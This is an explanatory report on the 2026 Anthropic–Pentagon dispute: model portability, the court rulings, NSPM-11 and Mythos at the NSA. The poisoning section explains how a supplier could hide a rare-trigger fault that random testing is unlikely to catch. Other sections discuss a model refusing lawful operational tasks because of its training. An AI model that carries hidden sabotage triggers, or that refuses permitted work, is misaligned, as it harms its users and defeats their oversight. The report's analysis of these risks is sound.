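None of these experiments followed users through a change of model, so the fall from 80 to 40 per cent in the example remains a guess. Kahn spoke of a slightly higher risk, which suggests she expected a smaller drop.

### Work that moves easily and work that does not

Kahn's point that Claude sat "on top" of existing software is the best argument that the Pentagon could replace it without great difficulty. Claude also appeared only in certain places, so there were fewer connections to redo.

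Reuters' sources described workflows and agents, which sounds like deeper use than the chatbot Kahn had in mind. She was talking about the classified networks, while some of the sources may have meant ordinary office systems. But a model can also run on top of other software and still have many programs that depend on its output. Removing such a model leaves the underlying software intact but breaks the work that people do with it every day.

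The senior official who told Reuters about the developers' frustration added that they should not rely on a single tool. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) supports this advice, reporting that skills drawn from the experience of several models reached 73.1 per cent accuracy, while those drawn from a single model reached between 36.0 and 59.4 per cent. Developers who try their work on two models notice sooner which instructions suit only one of them.

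The advice was easier to follow on unclassified networks, where GenAI.mil had offered Gemini since December 2025. Developers on classified networks had no second frontier model to test with. They could have written their prompts more plainly and kept a record of correct answers, but they had no authority to approve another model.

The easiest work to move to a new model is a single request whose answer a person reads, such as translating an article, summarising a press report or drafting a letter. The user notices most problems at once and can reword the request. Question answering over a set of documents is also fairly easy to move if the application finds the documents and the answer cites them, because a reader can check the citations whichever model wrote the answer.

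A workflow is harder to move to a new model when a program reads the model's answers, when one result feeds into the next, or when nobody kept examples of correct output. A workflow that takes ship names from reports and enters them in a shared database has all three problems if its builder left no tests. Engineers then need to run the old and new models on the same reports and examine every difference, which they can do only while they are still permitted to use the old model.

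Models that a supplier has trained further on a customer's data are probably the hardest to replace. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon covered some prototypes of such models. The further training changes the model's weights, so a new supplier cannot copy the result into a different model. The new supplier has to train its own model on the data, which it can do only if the Pentagon has kept the data and the right to give it to another company.

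## March to November 2026: the court dispute over whether a supplier could disable the model

On 9 March 2026 Anthropic sued the Pentagon in two courts, one in California and one in Washington, to overturn the supply chain risk designation. Both cases raised the technical question of what a supplier can do to a model already running on a military network.

The government relied mainly on a four-page memo that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's lead negotiator with Anthropic, had written on 2 March. Michael warned that the department would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party". In the memo and his later court declarations, he combined several fears that need separate answers. Anthropic might shut Claude down remotely, damage it with an update or deliver a version trained to fail. Claude might refuse a task in the middle of an operation without anyone at Anthropic intervening.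 Anthropic might also stop providing new versions.

Anthropic answered with sworn declarations from Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer, and Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs its public sector business. Both had an interest in the outcome, but the Pentagon controls the networks they described and could have produced evidence to contradict them. It produced none, so the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated their account of the technology as undisputed.

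### A shut-off or a harmful update

On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Ramasamy answered that a deployed model is static and that Anthropic has no way to access it. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, includes a tool that gives each prompt a risk score. But Anthropic can't see the scores, and the tool can't interrupt the model.

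In his next declaration, a week later, Michael no longer claimed that Anthropic could shut Claude off and discussed only updates. By the summer, government lawyers told the court that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". The evidence therefore rules out a kill switch for a copy on an isolated network.

Ramasamy's declaration also addresses most of the concern about updates, because any change to Claude has to arrive as a new model that the Pentagon tests and chooses to install. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. A model with frozen weights also does not learn from new data, so it would not "drift" as Michael had warned, getting worse as Anthropic fed it more.

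### A model trained to fail

The government's final argument was that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance", whatever the contract allowed. The government's lawyers called this model poisoning. Anthropic would not need access to the model after delivery, because the fault would already be in its weights.

Testing protects against this only in part. If a fault appears on a share p of prompts, and testers try n prompts chosen at random, the chance that they see it at least once is

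1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Testers who try 3,000 prompts have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that affects one prompt in a thousand, but only a 0.3 per cent chance of seeing one that affects one in a million. A saboteur would choose a rare trigger, such as a particular place name, and testers who never typed that name would not find the fault.

Still, the government had no evidence that Anthropic had done or planned anything of the kind. The Pentagon had tested and approved the installed versions before it called the company hostile. It was auditing its existing Anthropic software for malicious changes, and did not tell the court it had found any. Anthropic would also have had to choose a trigger without being able to see the department's prompts. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Hidden faults are therefore a reason to be careful with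 every new version from every supplier. Anthropic differed from other suppliers only in that the Pentagon said it no longer trusted the company.

### Refusals and new versions

The declarations are least reassuring about the fear that Claude will refuse tasks. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Anthropic has blocked Claude from performing certain tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a written constitution, which Kaplan described as a set of principles that includes balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm and respecting privacy and political freedom.

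This training stays in the model when it is moved to an isolated network, unlike the two limits in Anthropic's military contracts. A model trained to respect privacy might therefore refuse a request that both the law and the contract allow. For example, an analyst might ask it to work out from phone records where a foreign officer sleeps, and the model might treat the officer as a private person who needs protection.

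Tests are better at finding refusals than sabotage, because nobody is trying to hide refusals. If Claude refused one realistic prompt in a thousand, 3,000 tests would very probably show it. The user also sees a refusal at once, whereas sabotage might produce a wrong answer that looks right. But testers can't think of all the requests that will come up in a crisis, and only Anthropic can train a persistent refusal out of its model.

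Ramasamy's evidence makes the last fear, about new versions, seem more serious, because without Anthropic's cooperation the Pentagon has to accept the faults of the version it has. Anthropic offered to keep supplying models during a transition but was not obliged to. A contract can require a supplier to deliver, and a second supplier can take over if it doesn't. Neither helped the Pentagon much in March 2026, because it had no second model ready and had itself ordered Anthropic's products off its systems.

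### Two statutes, two courts

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. The statutes define the term similarly, but the differences affected the outcome.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" the system | Sabotage an information technology product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product |
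| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, the only court that may review such an action |
| Position in November 2026 | Designation set aside on 27 August | Designation upheld on 25 September; request for rehearing pending |

One statute refers to an "adversary", a label that is hard to apply to an American company with a top-secret clearance. The other refers to a "person", which the company certainly is, and uses the broader word "manipulate" where the first uses "subvert". Both statutes require the Secretary to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

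### California: no sign of a saboteur

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case is under way. It suspended the designation under § 3252 and the orders that President Trump and Hegseth had posted on 27 February. The injunction restored the situation that existed before those posts but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and move to other suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed a week later without asking for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

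In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the designation had no factual basis. Most of her reasons concern how the Pentagon reached its decision. Michael had finished his risk assessment one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Under the department's own regulations, the under secretary for intelligence should have done the assessment, and Michael was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time. The record contains no discussion of less intrusive measures, although the Pentagon could have removed Claude through ordinary procurement, with Anthropic's help.

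She also compared the government's warnings with its conduct. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, for example, made little sense if the government suspected Anthropic of sabotage. The government later discussed working with the company on Mythos, a newer model, and Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. By August her injunction had been in force for five months, and the government had not shown that the injunction had caused any harm.

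The government cited two incidents as evidence of an operational risk: Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025, and an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about a military operation, apparently the raid in Venezuela. Lin found nothing malicious in the refusals. She noted that Anthropic had taken no action after the question, and that Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to the use.

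Lin read § 3252 as covering hidden acts such as planting malicious code, not open arguments over a contract, even if they make the department trust the supplier less. She held that the designation violated the statute and Anthropic's right to a hearing beforehand, and that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids. She used the government's argument about poisoning as evidence of this motive, since if the danger existed whatever the contract allowed, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have saved Anthropic from the designation.

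All this is persuasive on sabotage but has little bearing on refusals. Lin asked whether anyone had caused the CDC's problem maliciously or carelessly. A refusal that nobody intended can still delay an operation, but she did not need to decide how likely that was.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the Washington case, criticised Lin's ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepted that the words "national security" should not end a court's review, but thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical model "reserves control over lawful military uses". That uncertainty is real and is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin's ruling allowed the Pentagon to do. The ruling did not allow the government to bar Anthropic from all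 federal work or to forbid defence contractors from doing any business with the company. The government admitted that it had no legal basis for the ban on contractors.

Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### Washington: an unreliable model is enough

On 8 April, three D.C. Circuit judges, Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, refused to suspend the other designation while they considered the case, but agreed to hear it quickly. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing on 19 May, Katsas and Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according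 to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas, joined by Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national security risk. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

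The word "constrained" suggests that Katsas was worried about a model that stops because of its own training, rather than one shut off by a kill switch. The D.C. Circuit gave three reasons for taking this danger seriously: Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude; those restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion"; and a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

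Lin and Katsas considered some of the same events but asked different questions. Lin asked whether the events showed that Anthropic might commit sabotage, and they plainly did not. Katsas asked whether the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would fail it, which is much easier to support. The two rulings therefore contradict each other less on the technology than the headlines suggest, and neither depends on Anthropic being able to access an installed model.

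Even so, the evidence for Katsas's fear is weak. The CDC's trouble with the commercial version does not show how often Claude Gov refuses military requests, which the Pentagon could have measured in its own tests. The quarrel over the operation is even weaker evidence, because a contract cannot stop an installed model from running. At most, the quarrel could leave commanders unsure whether they were allowed to use Claude, or whether Anthropic would train the next version to refuse.

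The reasoning is also hard to confine to one company, because other suppliers train their models to refuse some requests too. If restrictions that a supplier openly builds into its product can count as a supply chain risk, the Secretary could exclude many suppliers. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, objected to this in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warned of more uncertainty for contractors. A department worried about refusals would be no safer relying on a different single supplier. It would need a second model that can take over when the first refuses.

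The courts contradicted each other on the constitutional questions. Lin had found that the Pentagon was retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, but the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting an essential contract term. Lin had also found no urgency that could justify acting before Anthropic could respond, but the D.C. Circuit was satisfied that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards.

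Henderson, the dissenting judge, disagreed with the majority about the meaning of "supply chain risk". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse writes that she thought Anthropic "did fall within" the statute's definition, but that was the majority's position, so the summary has almost certainly left out a "not". On that reading, her objection is fundamental, because evidence that Claude refuses requests is irrelevant if a supplier's open restrictions are not the kind of risk Congress meant.

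Much depends on the meaning of "otherwise manipulate". The words end a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, so they could cover only similar, hostile acts. Read alone, they could cover any deliberate change to how a product works. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority took key parts of its reading from a dictionary, although Congress had described quite different threats. Anthropic had itself cited the Oxford English Dictionary on "sabotage", "malice" and "manipulation" in its April brief, alongside a Senate report on the bill. The narrow reading fits the list better, but the phrase "any person" gives the majority some support.

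### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had announced no decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive. Full-court rehearings are rare, though, and three reversals in eight years show that another is possible but are weak evidence that it is likely.

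A rehearing alone would not lift the designation. If Anthropic then won, the effect would depend on the grounds. The designation would probably end if the court ruled that open restrictions are not a supply chain risk, but it might stay in place while the Pentagon repeated the process if the court found only procedural errors. The D.C. Circuit took the second approach in August with Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company.

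Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not put Claude back on the classified networks. Anthropic told the court it was not trying to force the Pentagon to do business with it, and the Pentagon could keep requiring "any lawful use" terms that the company rejects. The Pentagon also expected to have moved its classified work to other models by October. The appeals court ruled 206 days after the designation, when the original 180-day deadline for removing Claude had already passed.

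Systems that have moved off Claude would therefore stay on their new models unless someone decided to repeat the whole replacement process to switch them back. The Pentagon would probably want a newer version of Claude than the one it removed, so the old test results would serve as a baseline but would not prove that the new version works.

Contractors would notice a reversal sooner, because they could again offer the Pentagon products that contain Claude, if its contracts allowed it. Some might not switch back to Claude. One of Anthropic's partners had already moved to a competing model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration before Lin's first order, and a company that has paid to change models has little reason to pay to change again while the government is still fighting the case.

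## June 2026: the presidential order against supplier shut-offs and single suppliers

On 5 June 2026, with both of Anthropic's lawsuits still pending, President Trump ordered the national security agencies to ensure that no supplier could switch off an AI system they depended on. The order, published as the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency that uses national security systems. Trump also told the agencies to bring in models from several suppliers and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year.

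Trump did not name a company, but Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, had "absolutely no question" that the order came from the Anthropic dispute, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. Jessica Tillipman, who specialises in procurement law at George Washington University, thought the administration was preparing more for the next dispute with a supplier than for the existing lawsuits.

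### What a contract clause can prevent

Under NSPM-11, agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" a system that personnel need for their missions. The sentence's qualifier, "without Federal Government knowledge and approval", may apply only to modifications. The White House's *Fact Sheet* applies it to disabling and degrading as well, so an agency could presumably approve a shutdown for maintenance.

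Agencies may enforce the rule through "contractual clauses or other means". A clause can forbid a company to turn off a model and make the company pay if it does, but a company that runs the model on its own servers will always be able to turn it off. Agencies can prevent this only by running a copy inside their own network, as the Pentagon already did with Claude. The rule therefore adds little protection for classified networks, but it could change how agencies buy services that run on a supplier's servers.

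The rule covers every "commercial entity", which includes the model's supplier and any cloud company that can switch off the processors running the model. An agency that uses a commercial cloud therefore cannot meet the rule literally. It has to accept the cloud company's promise not to switch them off, or run the model on government machines. Trump also asked for a plan, within 90 days, to give the agencies enough computing power, including new high-security facilities.

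When a model refuses a task because of its training, it is unclear whether that counts as the company preventing its use. If it does, most suppliers would break the rule, since they train their models to refuse some requests. NSPM-11 also requires systems to be "steerable", which it defines as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards chosen objectives. An agency could meet that requirement by retraining a model to stop refusing legitimate requests, but it would need the weights, the legal right to change them and staff who know how.

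No contract clause can make a company build the next version of a model. The government can demand delivery and claim damages, but damages would not give it a working model. A more useful clause would let an agency keep running its installed copy after the contract ends. That would protect users if the supplier left or retired the model, though the copy would still become outdated. The underlying problem, according to Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, is that the United States is a customer for a technology it "cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". He makes this point in Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations.

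Hardware failures need a different remedy, because no company intends them. Trump told agencies to test systems for reliability and availability, which should make failures rarer. But the public text does not require a fallback for when a system is down. It defines "AI incident response" to include recovery from malfunctions, but never uses the term elsewhere. The classified annex that Trump ordered may cover fallbacks.

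### Models from several suppliers

NSPM-11 gave agencies 120 days to change their procurement so that they could quickly bring in the most advanced models "from multiple vendors". According to the White House, the Pentagon had already announced agreements in May with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks. The White House blamed President Biden's policies for the earlier dependence on single suppliers.

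The order's stated aim is to close the gap between publicly available models and those available to national security staff. That aim is a reason to buy new models quickly, but it does not require anyone to approve two models for the same work. If eight suppliers each served a different office, every office would still depend on one company.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each supplier has a 3 per cent chance of withdrawing in a given year. If the whole department uses one supplier, there is a 3 per cent chance that every team loses its model. If the department divides its teams equally among eight suppliers, and no team has a second approved model, the chance that at least one supplier withdraws is

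1 − 0.97⁸ ≈ 22 per cent.

Each withdrawal would affect only an eighth of the teams, so a department-wide stoppage becomes very unlikely. But each team still has a 3 per cent chance of losing its model. If a team has a second model approved and tested for its work, and withdrawals are independent, its chance of losing both is 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.09 per cent.

Nguyen calls the use of several rival suppliers a hedge that keeps any one of them from becoming a "choke point". The hedge does strengthen the department's bargaining position, because it can refuse one supplier's terms more easily when others are already on its networks. But it protects a team in the middle of an operation only if someone has already connected a second model to the team's software and checked the model's answers.

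Two less prominent parts of the order could help with that. The order gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to start exchanging models and data for shared missions and to submit standard methods for testing AI. If an intelligence agency has already tested a model on translating intercepted messages, a military unit that does similar work could reuse the results, though it would still need approval for its own system.

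### Ending contracts with companies that break the policy

Agency heads must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. They can end a contract for default, when the company has broken it, or for convenience, when the government no longer wants the contract.

The rule does not explicitly ban AI companies from limiting how the government uses their products, but lawyers and journalists have read it more broadly than its wording supports. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) describes it as targeting companies that wish to set such limits. A Bloomberg article, reprinted in The Star as *Trump signs AI memo addressing issues in Anthropic-Pentagon feud*, noted that agencies do not have to demand "all lawful uses"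 or designate offending companies as supply chain risks.

An official could still argue that a contractual limit "prevents use", because a commander who respects the contract will not use the model for the forbidden task. A supplier could reply that the limit gives it no capability to stop an installed model. The policy is also addressed mainly to agencies, so it is hard to say exactly how a company would violate it. Tillipman was waiting to see how the rule would look "in a clause". The Pentagon has not yet written one, so suppliers cannot be sure what the rule requires of them.

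Trump set no minimum notice for these terminations and did not require a replacement to be ready first. An agency that ends a contract because the supplier threatened to withdraw could therefore leave its analysts suddenly without the model, which the rest of the order is meant to prevent. By contrast, the Pentagon's memo of 6 March gave its units 180 days.

The rule also covers contracts under which an offending company works as a subcontractor. Read literally, it could require the Pentagon to end Palantir's contract for Maven because of a dispute with the company that built the language model. The Pentagon would more likely tell Palantir to change models, but Maven's users would have no say in the timing.

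The case for the rule is deterrence. A company that expects to lose all its national security work, including work through contractors, has a strong reason not to interfere with a deployed system. But the threat is credible only if the government can do without the company, so the government still needs a second model ready.

Shanahan suggested that if the administration lost in court, it could use the new rule to try cancelling Anthropic's contracts again. Tillipman thought that was unlikely to succeed legally. Bloomberg had reported that some officials instead hoped the order might give the Pentagon political cover to quietly drop its claims against Anthropic while it brought in other suppliers, but the Pentagon did not drop them.

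### Waivers of up to a year

An agency head can grant a waiver to keep working with an offending company for up to a year if the relationship is necessary for national security. Acceptable reasons include operational needs, testing and sharing intelligence about threats. The agency must reduce the risks and supervise the work more closely. Its head must report each waiver in writing to Trump's science and national security advisers within 30 days of granting it.

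An agency can act in an emergency without waiting for the White House, because the report comes afterwards. The waiver is also easier to justify than the exemptions under the 6 March memo, which required a unit to have "no viable alternative". Under NSPM-11 a unit can prepare a second model without losing its claim to keep the first.

The inclusion of testing could matter most when one model replaces another, because a waiver could let engineers keep the old model to compare with the new one.

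A year may still be too short for the hardest cases if certifying a replacement takes 12 to 18 months, as one contractor had estimated. The text does not mention renewals. It also does not require agencies to create a waiver process, so a unit whose agency has none may have nowhere to apply.

### Mythos at the National Security Agency

The government was already making an exception for Anthropic when Trump signed the order. On 19 April Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic had given access to only about 40 organisations because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release. One of Axios' two unnamed sources said other parts of the Pentagon were using the model too.

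Bloomberg later reported that the NSA used Mythos to look for weaknesses in popular software, including Microsoft's. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. If so, Anthropic was closely supporting the NSA while the Pentagon was calling the company a security risk in court.

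The exception seems to have been made partly because of a hardware shortage. Intelligence agencies did not have enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and other companies, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*. Mythos also ran on older chips, which reportedly made it the only short-term option for the NSA's classified networks. The White House approved $9 billion for new chips, but Congress still had to agree.

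Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, personally approved the arrangement. The contract under negotiation reportedly barred the model from processing Americans' data and left out the "any lawful use" language the Pentagon had demanded. The government was therefore willing to accept a limit much like one it had rejected in February. The White House wanted to use the contract as a template for other companies.

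Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April, after the ban, so the NSA had taken on a new tool from a banned supplier, rather than just being slow to remove an old one. It did so because no other company could offer the same abilities on the NSA's existing machines. Banning a supplier doesn't create a substitute for its product, and here the substitute also depended on chips that would take time to buy and install.

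It is less certain that the NSA had a waiver under NSPM-11. Breaking Defense connected the waiver clause to Mythos, but Axios had reported the NSA's use of the model almost seven weeks before Trump signed the order, so the original permission must have had some other basis.

Guidance was less clear for users outside the NSA. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 10 June that agencies were pressing for new AI tools while the White House said nothing about Anthropic's.

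Two days later the government's export-control order led Anthropic to disable Mythos 5, the newer version, for all customers. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that some NSA analysts learned on 19 June that they would lose access. A second source said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under previous arrangements. A US official told The Economist's defence editor that the agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, had lost Mythos because their authority to use it came through Anthropic's early-access programme.

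These accounts leave open whether the model stopped working or the users lost permission to run it. Either way, part of the NSA lost the use of a model because of a government order, two weeks after Trump told agencies to prevent such interruptions. His rule applies to companies and adversaries, but not to the US government. A waiver would not have solved the problem, since it only lets an agency keep a contract and does not lift export controls.

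The interruption was fairly short. Moon (2026), in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, reported that by 27 June Anthropic had permission to restore access for selected organisations. On 1 July, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, reported that both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were about to return. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, took the episode as evidence that AI companies and their customers needed a more stable regulatory system. An agency planning its operations can prepare more easily for a ban with a set date than for an export order that is imposed and lifted within three weeks.

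### Who decides what a model may do

In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Rocco welcomed NSPM-11's faster approval of models from several suppliers and its review of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, who worked on military AI policy under Biden, found "more continuity than change" in the memorandum, especially in the principle that commanders remain responsible for how they use AI.

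Horowitz doubted whether people would trust this White House to carry out its own safeguards. The privacy group EPIC was harsher in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), which accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. The order forbids unlawful surveillance, but Anthropic had objected in February that some surveillance it considered dangerous was lawful.

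Nguyen separates who controls a deployed system from what the system may lawfully do. The shut-off rule gives control to the government but does not settle whether the supplier, the president, the courts or Congress should set the limits on use. Nguyen thinks Congress should. The choice affects continuity as well as rights, because if each administration can interpret the limits differently, a supplier may accept one contract and refuse its renewal, and users would have to change models again.

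### The autumn deadlines and Congress

Under the order, the Pentagon had 90 days, until 3 September, to update its directive on autonomous weapons. Other officials had the same deadline to produce a policy for AI in national security systems, the computing plan and the classified annex. Procurement changes, model exchanges and testing methods were due within 120 days, by 3 October. Small Wars Journal (2026) lists contract terminations among the 90-day tasks, but the order sets no date for them.

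The weapons update was still pending in the summer, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Shanahan had thought 90 days was enough for modest changes but not for a thorough revision. The public cannot check the annex, and the testing methods go to the White House first, to be published only "where appropriate". For users, a better measure of progress is whether a second model can do their work on their own network.

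A presidential order is also easy to reverse, as Trump showed by replacing Biden's. NSPM-11 gives no one outside the government a right to enforce it, and its programmes depend on money from Congress. Nguyen therefore wanted lawmakers to put its main elements into the annual defence and intelligence bills.

Congress had already directed the intelligence agencies, in the previous year's defence bill, to draft template contract terms that would reduce their dependence on suppliers' proprietary information and make systems easier to connect, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*. Such terms could help an agency take its prompts, data and test results to another supplier. But the bill did not require agencies to use them, and an agency may drop them to get a new model quickly.

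A separate Senate proposal would require competition for defence contracts in cloud services, data infrastructure and large AI models. It covers companies with at least $50 million in Pentagon contracts in any of the previous five years, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for certain requirements relating to cloud, data infrastructure*. Competition makes it more likely that a second company has a usable product, but it would not by itself pay to keep that product approved and tested after another company wins the contract.

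Representative Sam Liccardo proposed an amendment to stop agencies from blacklisting companies for refusing to deploy high-risk technology, but it failed in committee, according to Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*. Agencies would still have been free to change models for other reasons. One opponent objected that Congress had not yet worked out its approach to AI and should not try to fit the issue into an amendment.

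Congress had not finished the 2027 defence bill by early December. The House had passed its version on 22 July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published negotiated text on 8 December. The House published its own text the same day, and the two still differed, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also contains the year's intelligence authorisation, so one law could set terms for suppliers to both the military and the intelligence agencies.

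## Summer and autumn 2026: moving the work to other models

By June 2026, when President Trump told the national security agencies to guard against supplier shut-offs, the Pentagon had already moved its deadline for removing Claude twice. The six months that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in February would have ended on 27 August. The memo of 6 March allowed 180 days, which moved the deadline to 2 September. On 2 April Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, restarted the 180 days in a second memo. That made the final deadline 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1*.

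The two memos were almost identical, but in the second Davies no longer described Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk". The Pentagon did not answer Breaking Defense's questions about the change. A week before the second memo, Judge Rita Lin had suspended one of the two designations but left the department free to drop Claude by other lawful means. An order that didn't mention the designation was easier to defend, so Davies probably reissued the memo because of the ruling rather than because engineers had asked for more time.

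The engineers still gained time under the second memo. In March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, estimated that the move to other models in the Iran operations could not begin before mid-April. A start on 17 April would have left the engineers 165 days under the second memo, 27 more than under the first.

### From the Pentagon to the contractors

Each organisation below the Pentagon had to turn Davies's memo into instructions for its own staff and contractors. Although the Air Force's order filled less than a page, the service did not issue it until 21 May, 49 days after the second memo. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which develops technology for the service, took another 49 days. On 9 July it asked its contractors in a notice to report all use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and to remove them by 1 September.

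A contractor that first heard from the laboratory in July therefore had 23 days to search its systems and 54 to clear them, out of the 180 days Davies had allowed. Some contractors had heard earlier, since the laboratory told anyone who had already replied to disregard the notice. The laboratory set its deadline four weeks before the department's to leave time for paperwork and contract changes.

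Davies's first memo had given contracting officers 30 days to notify contractors. If the second memo kept that rule, every contractor should have received notice by 2 May. News of the ban spread faster than the formal notices. Air Force Times published a report in the spring that the department had ordered contractors to assess their reliance on Anthropic and start winding it down. A firm could have started looking for a replacement then, but without a notice it had no deadline and no contract change to cover the cost.

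### Finding Claude inside other companies' products

A contractor that buys Claude directly can close its account, but Claude is much harder to find inside another company's software. For example, an engineering firm might pay for a program that searches its technical drawings. The program's maker rents the text-summarising part from a second company, which sends the requests to Claude. The engineering firm has no contract with Anthropic, and its network records list only connections to the program's maker. To find out which model writes the summaries, the firm has to ask the maker, who has to ask the second company. If that company switches between models to save money, its answer may be out of date a month later.

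*U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, a guide for contractors from the law firm Taft, advised them to look for Claude in online services, developer tools and AI assistants bought from other companies. It also told them to check the tools they used to prepare bids and any internal system that processed federal data.

Hegseth had at first forbidden contractors any commercial activity with Anthropic, but the Pentagon later limited the ban to work on defence contracts. Contractors could then keep using Claude for civilian customers. This complicated the search, because they had to separate civilian from defence work even where the same programmers used the same tools for an airline and the Air Force.

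Contractors also had to certify that they had removed everything. Take a firm that uses 60 software products and asks each maker whether Claude is inside. If each maker has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly answering no, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrong answer is

1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 70 per cent.

The numbers are invented, but they show why an honest firm might hesitate to sign. Franklin Turner, the government contracts lawyer who had predicted a flurry of waiver requests, thought the Pentagon knew this. According to LexisNexis, he said "it's really hard for most vendors to certify" that Anthropic is gone from their whole supply chain.

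Contractors that found Claude in their systems still had to remove it without breaking the work that relied on it. Some had planned in March to remove it in a way that would let them restore it quickly. They were still waiting on 20 October, when 17 former national security officials asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear Anthropic's case, as Vincent reported the next day.

### The replacement models on classified networks

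OpenAI had a head start because Microsoft's cloud had been able to host OpenAI's models at every classification level since April 2025. OpenAI also reached an agreement with the Pentagon for classified work on the day of the ban. A few days later it published a clarification in *Our agreement with the Department of War*. The department accepted that the agreement prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had raised that use of purchased data in February. The Pentagon therefore still faced some contractual limits on use after changing supplier.

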